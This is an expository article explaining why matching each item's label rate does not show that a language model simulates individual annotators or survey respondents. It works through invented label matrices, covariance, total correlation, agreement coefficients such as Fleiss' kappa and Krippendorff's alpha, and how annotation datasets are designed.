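# Matching label rates versus simulating individual annotators across many items

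## Label rates, joint patterns and individual annotators

Machine-learning researchers often ask several people, called annotators, to label the same items. Annotators might mark online comments as toxic or not, or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Researchers usually store the results in a label matrix, a table with one row per annotator, one column per item and a label in each cell that an annotator filled. Language models can now produce such tables too. A model's table can resemble the human one in different ways: in its grand total, its columns, its rows or its individual cells.

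Here is a small invented matrix. Four annotators have read five comments and marked each as toxic (1) or not toxic (0).

| | 1: swearing at a referee | 2: swearing at a bus company | 3: joke about nuns | 4: joke about vicars | 5: threat of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cem | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share who say "toxic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

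The bottom line gives the label rates. A label rate is the share of annotators who give a certain label to one item. Statisticians call it a marginal because it appears in the margin of the table. A complete row is an annotator's answer profile, so Cem's is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The joint pattern is how labels on different items occur together within the same people. In this matrix, Ada and Ben flag swearing but not the jokes, Cem and Dora do roughly the reverse, and nobody flags both comment 1 and comment 3. The label rates alone do not show this split.

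Real annotation matrices are mostly empty. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) uses 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators in total. A typical post has only three labels, so about five in six cells are empty. In survey studies, the rows of the same table are respondents and the columns are questions.

### Four things a model can match

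Suppose that a model produces its own labels for the five comments. There are four things it might get right.

| What the model matches | In the example |
|---|---|
| The overall rate over all items | 11 of the 20 labels are "toxic", or 55% |
| Each item's label rates | 50, 50, 50, 25 and 100% |
| The joint pattern in a population of unnamed annotators | Two people flag the swearing and neither joke; two flag at least one joke and none of the swearing |
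| The labels of identified annotators | Ada lets comment 3 pass and Cem flags it |

The overall rate is easy to match. Suppose four simulated annotators all flag both jokes and all let the threat pass, while three of them flag comment 1. Their overall rate is also 11 out of 20.

A model with the right label rate for every comment is far more useful, because it separates the comments that everyone condemns from those that divide people. But it can produce those rates without simulating anybody, since a researcher can ask it directly what percentage of people would call each comment toxic. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) makes the same point about surveys. If one direct question about the population can yield the published percentages, then getting the same percentages from a panel of simulated respondents is not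 enough to show that the panel simulates individuals.

To match the joint pattern, a model must produce simulated annotators who each label many items. They don't have to be matched to particular real annotators, such as Ada, and the order of the rows doesn't matter. To check the joint pattern, researchers can compare how strongly the labels on pairs of items are associated, or they can compare whole answer profiles. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, a study of simulated survey respondents, stress the difference between these checks, because agreement on every pair of questions does not determine which complete profiles occur.

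When annotators are identified, the rows are no longer interchangeable. The model gets a comment and Ada's identity, or some information about her, and the researcher scores its answer against Ada's own label. This is a linked prediction, which annotation researchers also call perspectivist prediction.

A model that gets every cell right also gets every rate and pattern in the matrix right. Actual models make errors, though, and an ordinary score measures one property at a time, so a good score on one property doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose each of a hundred annotators has a 30% chance of flagging a certain joke. A model that predicts "not toxic" for each of them individually will be right about seventy times, but its label rate for the joke will be 0 instead of 30%. Simulated annotators can likewise flag comments 1 and 2 together, as Ada and Ben do, and still flag both far too often.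 Kumagae and Kaneko cite a similar warning from Park and colleagues, who built simulated respondents from interviews with Americans. Such agents may predict their own respondents' answers well but, as a sample, misrepresent how attitudes go together. Researchers therefore have to test each of the four properties separately and base their claims about the model on the tests it passed.

### Where the question arises

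Developers train chatbots on human ratings and then describe the result as reflecting human preferences. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare model replies, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its early model InstructGPT, reports that the preferences came from about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. A single label doesn't show how divided people are about an item. Researchers also can't always reconstruct each rater's set of labels, since raters' identities are not reliably available, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference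 Data* (2026) notes. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or down-weight the items with the most disagreement. A reward model trained this way may agree quite well with its raters taken together without resembling any individual rater.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, describe a growing body of work that tries language models as direct substitutes for annotators. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, survey researchers use simulated respondents to estimate the distribution of opinions, study groups that are hard to recruit and pilot questionnaires. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that marketing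 researchers have proposed them mainly for early stages such as pretests. Which kind of match matters depends on the use. A firm that wants to know what share of people would find an advertisement offensive needs a label rate. But even accurate label rates won't show whether the people who object to one advertisement are the same people who object to another.

### Soft labels and annotator models

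For a long time, the standard response to disagreement between annotators was to remove it, most simply by majority vote. Dawid and Skene published a subtler method in 1979, which Xu and Jurgens (2026) place at the start of their survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus*. The method assumes that each item has one true label that nobody observes, and it estimates those labels and each annotator's error rates together. It models annotators individually, but only as sources of error. Later writers doubted that each item has a single true label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that labels also vary because people genuinely disagree, because the task is subjective, or because several answers are plausible, and that this variation affects the data, the models and the evaluation.

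If the disagreement is information, a model can learn from it. Soft-label learning does so by keeping each item's label rates and using them as the training target. The idea goes back some way: *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) counts a 2008 paper by Sheng and colleagues among its sources. A well-known later example is Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, who asked more than 2,500 online workers to sort small photographs into ten categories such as cat, deer and truck, and collected about 51 judgements per photograph. The ordinary training target would have been the one correct category. They used the full set of shares instead, and trained their networks to minimise, averaged over photographs, the cross-entropy

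$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_{\theta}(c \mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x)$ is the share of people who put photograph $x$ in category $c$ and $p_{\theta}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to that category. The sum is smallest when the two distributions coincide. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, go further and hold that, where annotators legitimately disagree, this distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of some truth behind it. That may well be right for a single item. But the formula has an index for categories and one for photographs, and none for people. Each worker had sorted 200 photographs, so the raw data did contain answer profiles; the soft labels dropped them.

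Annotator modelling keeps each person's labels together across items. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues objected that a majority vote treats one person's judgements of different items as independent, when they are often correlated because the same person with the same views makes all of them. One of their networks has a shared part that processes the text and a small separate output layer, or head, for each annotator, which learns from the posts that this annotator labelled. They still took a vote among the heads and compared it with the human majority, so the individual predictions served partly as a means to a better aggregate. They also used the spread among the heads as a measure of uncertainty. A head per annotator becomes unwieldy with a large crowd, so other models represent each annotator as an embedding, a short list of numbers that one common network combines with the text. Xu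 and Jurgens credit this approach with scaling to thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few items.

The competition Learning With Disagreements, which ran in 2021, 2023 and 2025, has included both kinds of task. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people rated a curt "hi" for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. Annotators A812 and A814 chose 1, A815 chose 2 and A813 chose 3. In the soft-label task, a system must predict the distribution, which is a half on 1, a quarter on 2 and a quarter on 3. In the perspectivist task, it must predict each annotator's label, such as A813's 3. The distribution can be computed from the four individual labels, but it doesn't show who chose which. Both tasks, however, score each item separately and then average the scores, so neither directly tests whether a simulated annotator's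 labels on different items are related in the way a person's are.

### Silicon samples and persona prompts

The same problem also arose in survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographic answers of thousands of participants in large US surveys into short first-person backstories, one for each participant. They then had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continue each backstory as that person. They called the result a silicon sample.

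They had a statistical reason to borrow the backstories from a real survey. The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, and a model that learned from their text is skewed accordingly. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the silicon sample estimates

$$P(V) = \sum_{B} P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

in which the model supplies only $P(V \mid B)$, how people with a given background vote, and a nationally representative survey supplies $P(B)$, how common that background is. The correction works only if the model has the first part right.

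A model needs what Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in its output must mirror those in human sub-populations. One of their four criteria, pattern correspondence, requires the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour that one would observe in human data, so matching the joint pattern was a requirement from the start. They did not require a model to match individuals, and wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that the model can simulate a specific person. This is easy to miss because their design pairs every human participant with one silicon subject. Most later tests of joint patterns have also used simulated survey respondents, so applying their results to people who label comments or chatbot replies is an inference.

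The backstory was an early persona prompt, which is a description of a person that the researcher puts before the question so that the model answers as that person would. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the prompts from 47 papers by form. Some assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some use the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some imitate an interview in which the respondent has already stated her gender and race. The demographic information can come in plain words, as fields from a form, or through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", which leaves the model to infer the rest.

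Persona prompting has spread from surveys to annotation. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) gives the model a text and asks how a person of a stated gender, race, age band, education and political affiliation would rate its toxicity. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) uses personas such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male" and compares the results with the annotations of real demographic groups. Sarumi and colleagues tried to simulate particular people more closely. For a set of Brexit tweets with six human annotators, they wrote individual personas based on what the dataset's creators had disclosed about the annotators, and a second version that described only the group.

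A demographic persona still describes a type of person. Doudkin's panels contain 500 simulated respondents with four attributes each, but only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, depending on the panel. Respondents who share a prompt can differ only through randomness in how the model generates answers. Kumagae and Kaneko observe that most studies put each question to the model separately, which randomly combines the answers to different questions among simulated respondents with the same attributes. They and some others include earlier answers in the prompt so that later ones can depend on them. For the model to answer for Ada rather than for any woman of her age and education, the prompt must also include something particular to her. One team in the 2025 competition used ten of each annotator's earlier labels.

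## Why matching every item's label rate does not fix who gives which labels

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora answer four new yes/no items and split two against two on each, so the label rate is 50% on all four. Both matrices in the table below fit those rates. Each string gives one person's answers to items 1 to 4 in order, with 1 for yes.

| | Matrix A | Yeses in A | Matrix B | Yeses in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
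| Ada | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 1 0 1 0 | 2 |
| Cem | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 2 |
| Dora | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |
| Share who say yes to each item | 50% | | 50% | |

In matrix A, Ada and Ben say yes to all four items, and Cem and Dora say yes to none. In matrix B, each person says yes to two items, and no two people pick the same pair. A model that learns from soft labels gets the same training targets from both matrices, one half for each item.

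There are six ways to choose the two people who say yes to an item, so $6^4 = 1{,}296$ different matrices, including A and B, have a 50% rate on all four items. In 6 of them the same two people say yes to every item, as in A, and in 90 of them everyone says yes to exactly two items, as in B.

The difference matters when one person labels several items. If a website hires one of the four annotators at random to decide which of four comments to remove, that person will remove either all or none of them in matrix A, but always two in matrix B.

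### The spread of annotators' totals

A simple way to tell the matrices apart is to count each annotator's yeses and see how much the counts vary. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if an annotator says yes to item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the annotator's total. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(Y_j)+2\sum_{j<k}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_j,Y_k).$$

The label rates determine each item's variance. An item with a yes-rate of $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 here, so the four variances add up to 1 in both matrices. The label rates don't determine the covariance of two items, which is the share of annotators who say yes to both minus the share expected if the two answers were unrelated.

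In matrix A, half the annotators say yes to both items in any pair, compared with a quarter if answers were unrelated. Each of the six pairs therefore has a covariance of 0.25. Each covariance counts twice in the variance of the totals, so the pairs add 3 to the items' own variances, which sum to 1, giving a variance of 4. In matrix B, nobody says yes to both items 1 and 4, or to both 2 and 3. Those two pairs each have a covariance of −0.25 and the other four have zero, so the variance is 1 − 1 = 0. If annotators answered every item independently, the expected variance would be 1. Randomly reassigning each item's labels among the four people gives the same expected value, which is the idea behind the shuffled null.

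Psychologists have long used these quantities to judge questionnaires. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well $r$ questions hang together as one scale, is

$$\alpha_{\text{Cronbach}}=\frac{r}{r-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(Y_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}\right).$$

It equals 1 for matrix A and 0 for independent answers. For matrix B it is undefined because the totals don't vary. Huang, Li and Shao (2026) point out in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* that the questions' separate answer distributions do not determine this number.

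Huang and colleagues' experiments with survey respondents show how large this error can be. One of their baselines is a language model fine-tuned on one question at a time, which answers each question independently. They tested it on four unseen questions about teachers' confidence in their own work. Fine-tuning brought the simulated answer rates much closer to the human ones. For the model Ministral-3-8B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.141 to 0.020. But the gap between the simulated and human Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, grew from 0.808 to 0.831. Alpha can't exceed 1, so if the teachers' value was higher, the simulated one was at most 0.17. The model had captured how many teachers feel confident about each task, but almost nothing about whether they are the same teachers. Huang and colleagues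 treat this as a reason to learn the rates and the joint pattern separately, then reweight complete simulated questionnaires until the rates fit.

A variance of 1 in the totals doesn't prove that annotators answered independently, though. Four people with the answers 1110, 1101, 0010 and 0001 also split two against two on every item, and their totals of 3, 3, 1 and 1 have a variance of 1. Yet items 1 and 2 always get the same answer, and items 3 and 4 always get opposite answers. The variance is still 1 because the positive covariance between items 1 and 2 cancels the negative covariance between items 3 and 4.

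### How much room the label rates leave

Label rates do put some limits on the joint pattern. If a share $p$ of annotators says yes to one item and a share $q$ says yes to another, then the share who say yes to both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{yes to both})\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

The upper limit holds because everyone who says yes to both items also says yes to the less popular one. The lower limit holds because two groups that together make up more than 100% of the annotators have to overlap. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

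When two items each have a 50% label rate, their overlap can be anything from 0 to 50%. In Matrix A, the overlap is 50% for every pair. In Matrix B, it is 0% for items 1 and 4 and for items 2 and 3, and 25% for the other four pairs, as expected if the answers were independent.

The range of possible overlaps shrinks as items become less contested. If 90% say yes to one item and 80% to another, between 70% and 80% must say yes to both, and independent answers would give 72%. If everyone says yes to an item, as with the threat of violence in the earlier example, its overlap with another item must equal the other item's yes rate. So on a dataset of obvious cases, a model with accurate label rates will get many overlaps nearly right even if it doesn't simulate individual annotators. Contested items are much better for distinguishing it from a model that does.

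When labels are rare, the range of possible overlap between the people who give them can be narrow in percentage points but wide in proportion. Suppose 2% of annotators flag one comment and 3% flag another. At most 2% can flag both, but only 0.06% would if the answers were independent. The number of people who flag both could therefore be over thirty times what a model that ignores the joint pattern would produce. This difference matters to anyone who wants to find the small group of annotators who object to a certain kind of remark.

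The pairs also constrain one another. Every pair of items can reach its upper bound at once, as in matrix A, but the lower bounds are generally incompatible. With three items at 50%, if nobody says yes to both items 1 and 2, then everyone says yes to one of them, so anyone who says yes to item 3 has also said yes to item 1 or 2. The variance formula gives the general limit. Because a variance can't be negative, the six covariances in the example can't sum to less than −0.5, which is their sum in matrix B. For $m$ items with equal variance, the average correlation between items can't fall below $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.01 for 100 items, but it can be as high as 1. In a long labelling task, annotators can therefore each lean strongly towards yes or no, but their labels can't be strongly negatively correlated across all pairs of items at once.

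### Total correlation

A more complete measure counts every kind of dependence among the items. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an answer is. A yes/no answer that splits people evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that everyone gives has an entropy of 0. The total correlation of $m$ items is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the complete answer profile:

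$$\mathrm{TC}=\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(Y_j)-H(Y_1,\dots,Y_m).$$

The entropies of the four items sum to 4 bits in both matrices. Matrix A contains only two profiles, each held by half the annotators, so its joint entropy is 1 bit and its total correlation is 3 bits. Once we know Ada's answer to one item, we know her other three. Matrix B contains four equally common profiles, so its joint entropy and total correlation are both 2 bits. If people answered independently, all sixteen profiles would be equally common, the joint entropy would be 4 bits and the total correlation would be zero.

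The total correlation is thus higher than it would be under independence for both A and B, while the variance of the totals is higher for one and lower for the other. The total correlation also detects dependence that doesn't appear in any pair of items. Suppose annotators' answers to two items are independent and evenly split, and they say yes to a third item exactly when those two answers differ. Every pair of items is then independent, but the total correlation is 1 bit.

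Total correlation is hard to estimate from a sample. The numbers above treat the four rows as the whole population, or as four equally common types of people in it. A sample of $n$ annotators can contain at most $n$ different profiles, so the measured joint entropy can't exceed $\log_2 n$. If 500 people toss a coin for each of 20 items, the separate entropies add up to about 20 bits, but the measured joint entropy can't be more than about 9, so the sample appears to have at least 11 bits of dependence where there is none. Comparing the result with shuffled data of the same size helps to some extent. But with enough items, nearly every annotator has a unique profile both before and after the shuffle, so the plain estimate of total correlation can't distinguish the real data from the shuffled data.

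### Agreement coefficients

The two most common agreement coefficients for more than two annotators can't distinguish matrix A from matrix B. Using them to check whether simulated annotators agree as much as real ones would therefore miss the difference. The check seems natural because annotation projects usually report how far their annotators agree.

Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that one would expect by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* writes the observed part in terms of $x_{ic}$, the number of annotators who put item $i$ in category $c$. With $J$ annotators, the share of pairs of annotators who agree on item $i$ is

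$$P_i=\frac{\sum_c x_{ic}^2-J}{J(J-1)}.$$

For an item with two yeses and two noes this is (4 + 4 − 4)/12, or one third. The chance level comes from the overall shares of yes and no, and is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. So

$$\kappa=\frac{1/3-1/2}{1-1/2}=-\frac13$$

in both matrices. The formula uses only the counts per item, and neither the counts nor the formula contain any reference to who gave which label.

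Comparing the annotators in pairs shows the same thing. In matrix A, Ada and Ben agree on every item, as do Cem and Dora, while the other four pairs agree on none. In matrix B, four pairs agree on half the items and two pairs agree on none. Average agreement is one third in both matrices, so it hides the two camps in matrix A, which are visible in how agreement varies from pair to pair.

Krippendorff's alpha is popular because it works with missing labels and many kinds of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and computes both from a table of pairs of values that occur on the same item. He enters each pair in both orders, so the table doesn't record who gave which value. In his example, Meg and Owen judge ten items. On the first, Meg answers 0 and Owen answers 1, which he enters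 as both 0–1 and 1–0.

In that example, Meg has two 1s, Owen has four, and alpha is 0.095. They disagree on items 1, 3, 6 and 9. If they swapped their answers to items 1, 3 and 6, Meg would have five 1s and Owen only one, but alpha would still be 0.095. Alpha is also the same for matrices A and B, at −0.25. This differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because alpha corrects for the small number of labels.

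Krippendorff designed the coefficient to show how far data can be trusted to represent the things that people judged. Treating the judges as interchangeable is reasonable for that purpose, not a defect. Whether a simulated annotator behaves like one person across items is a different question.

*Rating experiments in forestry* (Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction using 36 experiments in Britain in which every participant judged every tree. Groups of 9 to 20 people, most of them employees of the state forestry service, marked the trees they would fell. The paper distinguishes an active process, which shows in how many trees each person marks, from a passive one, which shows in how many people mark each tree, and describes Fleiss' kappa as strongly passive. Agreement was only slight to fair, and the paper notes that a group with low agreement may contain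 subgroups. Kappa alone can't show whether it does, because it is equally low for matrix A, which has two perfectly clear subgroups, and for matrix B, where all four people differ.

Some agreement coefficients do distinguish matrix A from matrix B. One is Conger's kappa, which takes the chance level from each annotator's own label rates. *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* defines expected agreement by calculating how often each pair of annotators would agree if the two answered independently, then averaging over the pairs. In matrix A, Ada and Ben always say yes and Cem and Dora always say no, so the expected agreement is 1 for each of those two pairs and 0 for the other four. The average is one third, which equals the observed agreement, so Conger's kappa is 0. In matrix B it is −1/3.

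Conger's kappa can therefore detect that some annotators say yes more often than others, but not which items they say yes to. Suppose Ada and Ben both answer 1100, while Cem and Dora both answer 0011. Everyone again has two yeses, every item splits two against two, and Conger's kappa is −1/3, as in matrix B. But the annotators now form two camps with opposite views, like the people who objected to swearing and those who objected to jokes.

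### A persona ensemble with human-like agreement

An experiment with persona prompts shows where this matters. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had simulated readers decide which of two stories more closely resembled a third. They wrote 31 personas, including a postcolonial critic, a taxi driver and a sixteenth-century pirate, and gave each to three language models, for 93 readers in total. Each reader judged every item ten times, and its most frequent answer became its label for that item.

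Krippendorff's alpha for the 93 readers was 0.42. Upravitelev and colleagues compared this with the organisers' figure of 0.33 for the task's human annotators, and noted that the organisers had kept only difficult cases. They concluded that the personas agreed about as much as people did, or more, and that the remaining disagreement reflects real differences of interpretation inherent in the task. They did not claim that each persona judged stories as one consistent reader would.

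Their alpha couldn't support such a claim anyway. Randomly reassigning each item's 93 labels among the personas would leave alpha at 0.42, even though the postcolonial critic might get the pirate's answer on one item and the taxi driver's on the next, and no persona would have a recognisable outlook any more. The average rate at which two personas are wrong on the same item was 0.164 among the personas with an explicit method of interpretation and 0.173 among the lay personas. Shuffling labels within each group wouldn't change these rates either, because they depend only on how many personas in the group get each item wrong.

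The figures are also weaker evidence of differences in interpretation than they may appear. Within a single model, alpha was 0.73, 0.72 and 0.49. The combined value is lower than all three, so readers that run on different models must agree less than readers on the same model. Much of the disagreement in the ensemble therefore probably comes from the choice of model rather than the personas. Taking the most frequent of ten answers also removes randomness, which most likely raised the agreement. Testing whether the personas resemble human readers would require linked labels for both groups, to check, for instance, whether two people who agree about one set of stories also tend to agree about others.

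### When the model answers each item separately

The way researchers generate the matrix also limits which patterns it can contain. If each item goes to the model in a separate query, as in most survey simulations, only the persona can connect a simulated annotator's answers.

Let $Z$ be everything that stays the same across one simulated annotator's queries. The law of total covariance, a standard result in probability, splits the covariance of two items into two parts:

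$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid Z)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}\big(P(Y_1{=}1\mid Z),\,P(Y_2{=}1\mid Z)\big).$$

The expectation on the left is the average covariance among annotators who share the same persona. The covariance on the right measures how much the two yes-probabilities rise and fall together across personas. If the model answers each item in a separate query, the two answers are independent given the persona, so the expectation is zero and any remaining covariance comes from differences between personas.

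Suppose two personas are equally common, and one raises the probability of a yes from 0.5 by $\delta$ on both items while the other lowers it by $\delta$ on both. The covariance between the two items' labels is $\delta^2$ and each item's variance is 0.25, so the correlation is $4\delta^2$.

| Shift $\delta$ | Yes-probability for the two personas | Share who say yes to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
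| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 26% | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 41% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 50% | 1 |

The label rate is 50% in every row. Moving opinions by ten percentage points in each direction would be quite a strong persona effect in many surveys, but it leaves the two items almost unrelated. We get matrix A only in the last row, where the persona completely determines the answer.

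By the same reasoning, if the personas account for a share $R_j$ of the variance in item $j$'s labels, the correlation between two items' labels from separate queries is at most $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ in absolute value. Suppose human annotators' labels on two comments have a correlation of 0.5, and the personas account for 10% of the variance on each comment. Separate queries can then produce a correlation of at most 0.1, no matter how good the model is.

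Human annotators aren't subject to this limit, because people with the same demographic description still differ from each other in lasting ways. Suppose there are two equally large groups of annotators, and that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes to every item, while everyone else says no to every item. Across all annotators, the correlation between any two items is 1. If a model is given the group as its persona and learns each group's yes-rate perfectly, it will say yes to each item independently with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the correlation between any two items will be only 0.04. So even correct label rates within every demographic group don't ensure the right joint pattern of labels.

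Making the model always give its most likely answer can raise the correlation. The persona with a yes-probability of 0.6 then always answers yes, the one with 0.4 always answers no, and the correlation rises from 0.04 to 1. But this adds no information about any annotator, and all simulated annotators with the same prompt get identical rows. Doudkin's panels would contain at most 120 different answer profiles, one for each distinct prompt.

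A high correlation may also come from parts of $Z$ that have nothing to do with people. Kumagae and Kaneko randomly gave each simulated respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three persona formats, to make their results less dependent on wording. If one format makes a model more likely to answer yes on all items, the items will become correlated across respondents. The same can happen when a panel mixes several models, as the narrative-similarity ensemble did. So a positive correlation under separate queries shows that something in the set-up affects several answers, but the researcher still has to find out whether it was the description of the person.

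Including earlier answers in each prompt removes the limit. Kumagae and Kaneko included up to three at a time. The model's answers can then go together across items as people's do, but only if the model has learned which answers people tend to give together.

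## Preparing the annotation data and the reference scores

To test a joint pattern, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person, so each annotator needs one identifier for the whole project. An annotator who gets a new identifier with every batch will appear in the data as several people who each labelled very little. Each annotator must also label several items, and the items that different annotators label must overlap, because researchers can only tell whether two comments offend the same people if some people have read both. Some annotators should also label the same items twice, so that researchers can distinguish a lasting but unusual opinion from a careless click.

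### Why one label per annotator is not enough

Matrices A and B both had four items that split people evenly. Suppose one of them describes a large population, and a researcher asks 4,000 people from it about one randomly chosen item each. With either matrix, the researcher gets about 1,000 answers per item, about half of them yes. Recruiting more people doesn't help tell the matrices apart, because the probability of each answer depends only on that item's label rate.

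If each person labels two items, the data can distinguish populations A and B, because half the people who see items 1 and 4 say yes to both in A and nobody does in B. Two labels per person still can't reveal a three-item pattern, such as people flagging a third item exactly when their answers to the first two differ. Without further assumptions, $k$ labels per person reveal only the joint distribution of answers to any $k$ items.

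Research on learning from human preferences contains several proofs of this kind. Most assume that a person has a hidden score for each chatbot reply, and that the probability of choosing one reply over another rises with the difference in scores. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that anonymous comparisons can't show how much these differences vary between people. Their proof covers every method that fits a model by minimising an average loss over the data, which includes most machine learning methods.

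They also showed that pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person are enough. Let $p$ be one person's probability of preferring the second reply. If that person makes the same comparison twice, independently, the probability of choosing the second reply both times is $p^2$. Averaged over people, this gives the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p)=\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2.$$

If everyone is undecided, with $p=0.5$, a quarter of people choose the second reply twice. If half the people always choose it and half never do, half choose it twice. Single answers split evenly in both cases. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict what would happen if both comparisons were the same. This avoids the need for repeated labels, but the result depends on how accurate the model's predictions are for a kind of pair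 that may not appear in its training data.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) extends the negative result to any finite number of anonymous comparisons across any number of questions. Such data show which reply people prefer overall, but not whether their disagreement reflects lasting differences between them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking about three replies at a time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their reason: if groups' preferences differ systematically, two-way comparisons can mix them in ways that nobody can separate without further structure. A ranking of three replies probably helps because it contains three linked comparisons by one person.

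Even a population average may require linked labels. Suppose 40% of users find model X 1 point more useful than model Y on some scale, and 60% find Y more useful by half a point. On average, X is better by 0.1. But votes don't rise in proportion to usefulness. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a vote for X is $1/(1+e^{-\beta L})$, where $L$ is X's advantage for that user. With $\beta=5$, the first group votes for X 99% of the time and the second 8% of the time, so X gets only 44% of the votes. Adding more voters with one vote each would only make the estimate of that 44% more precise.

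Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many repeats solve this problem. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average usefulness between any two models, on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats of a comparison per sampled user are necessary and sufficient. A naive method, which estimates each user's preference separately and averages the estimates, needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats. The result doesn't give a specific number to plan for, because the constants depend on $\beta$. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. But it does show how sparse existing data are. An early release from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot replies, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each,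 usually on different questions.

Under stronger assumptions, *One for All* (2022) derives conditions on the number of items and comparisons for identifying everyone's position in a space shared by people and items, where each person prefers the nearer of two items. In the simplest version, people report how much nearer one item is, not just which is nearer. Each person's position in $d$ dimensions then consists of $d$ unknown numbers that affect only that person's answers, so each person has to make at least $d$ comparisons. Including more people can help estimate the shared measure of distance, but it doesn't lower this minimum.

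### How much real datasets overlap

The four datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues used in the 2025 competition differ greatly in design. The last two columns below follow from the published counts, assuming annotators got items at random.

| Dataset | Items | Labels | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Expected annotators shared by two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversations (CSC) | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 | 37 | 0.02 |
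| Irony in nine languages (MultiPICo) | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 | 186 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases (Par) | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 500 | 4 |
| Logical inference (VariErr NLI) | 500 | 1,933 | 4 | at most 483 | under 4 |

MultiPICo looks like the best source because it has hundreds of annotators, and each labelled almost 200 items on average. But an item has only about five labels, so a given annotator has a chance of roughly 1% of having labelled it. The chance of having labelled two particular items is the square of that, and multiplying by 506 annotators gives

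$$506\times\left(\frac{94{,}342}{18{,}778\times 506}\right)^2\approx 0.05.$$

So only about one pair of items in twenty shares even one annotator, and a correlation needs at least dozens of shared annotators. The overlap also depends on language. If the annotators were split equally among the nine languages and each worked in only one, each language would have about 56 annotators. Two items in the same language would then share 0.45 annotators on average, and two items in different languages would share none.

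The project collected enough labels. If the same 506 people had all labelled the same 50 items, it would have needed 25,300 labels, about a quarter of what it collected, and every pair of those items would have had 506 shared annotators. The standard error of a correlation near zero would then be about 0.04. A project that needs broad coverage can combine the two designs by giving everyone a common block of items and spreading the remaining labels across other items.

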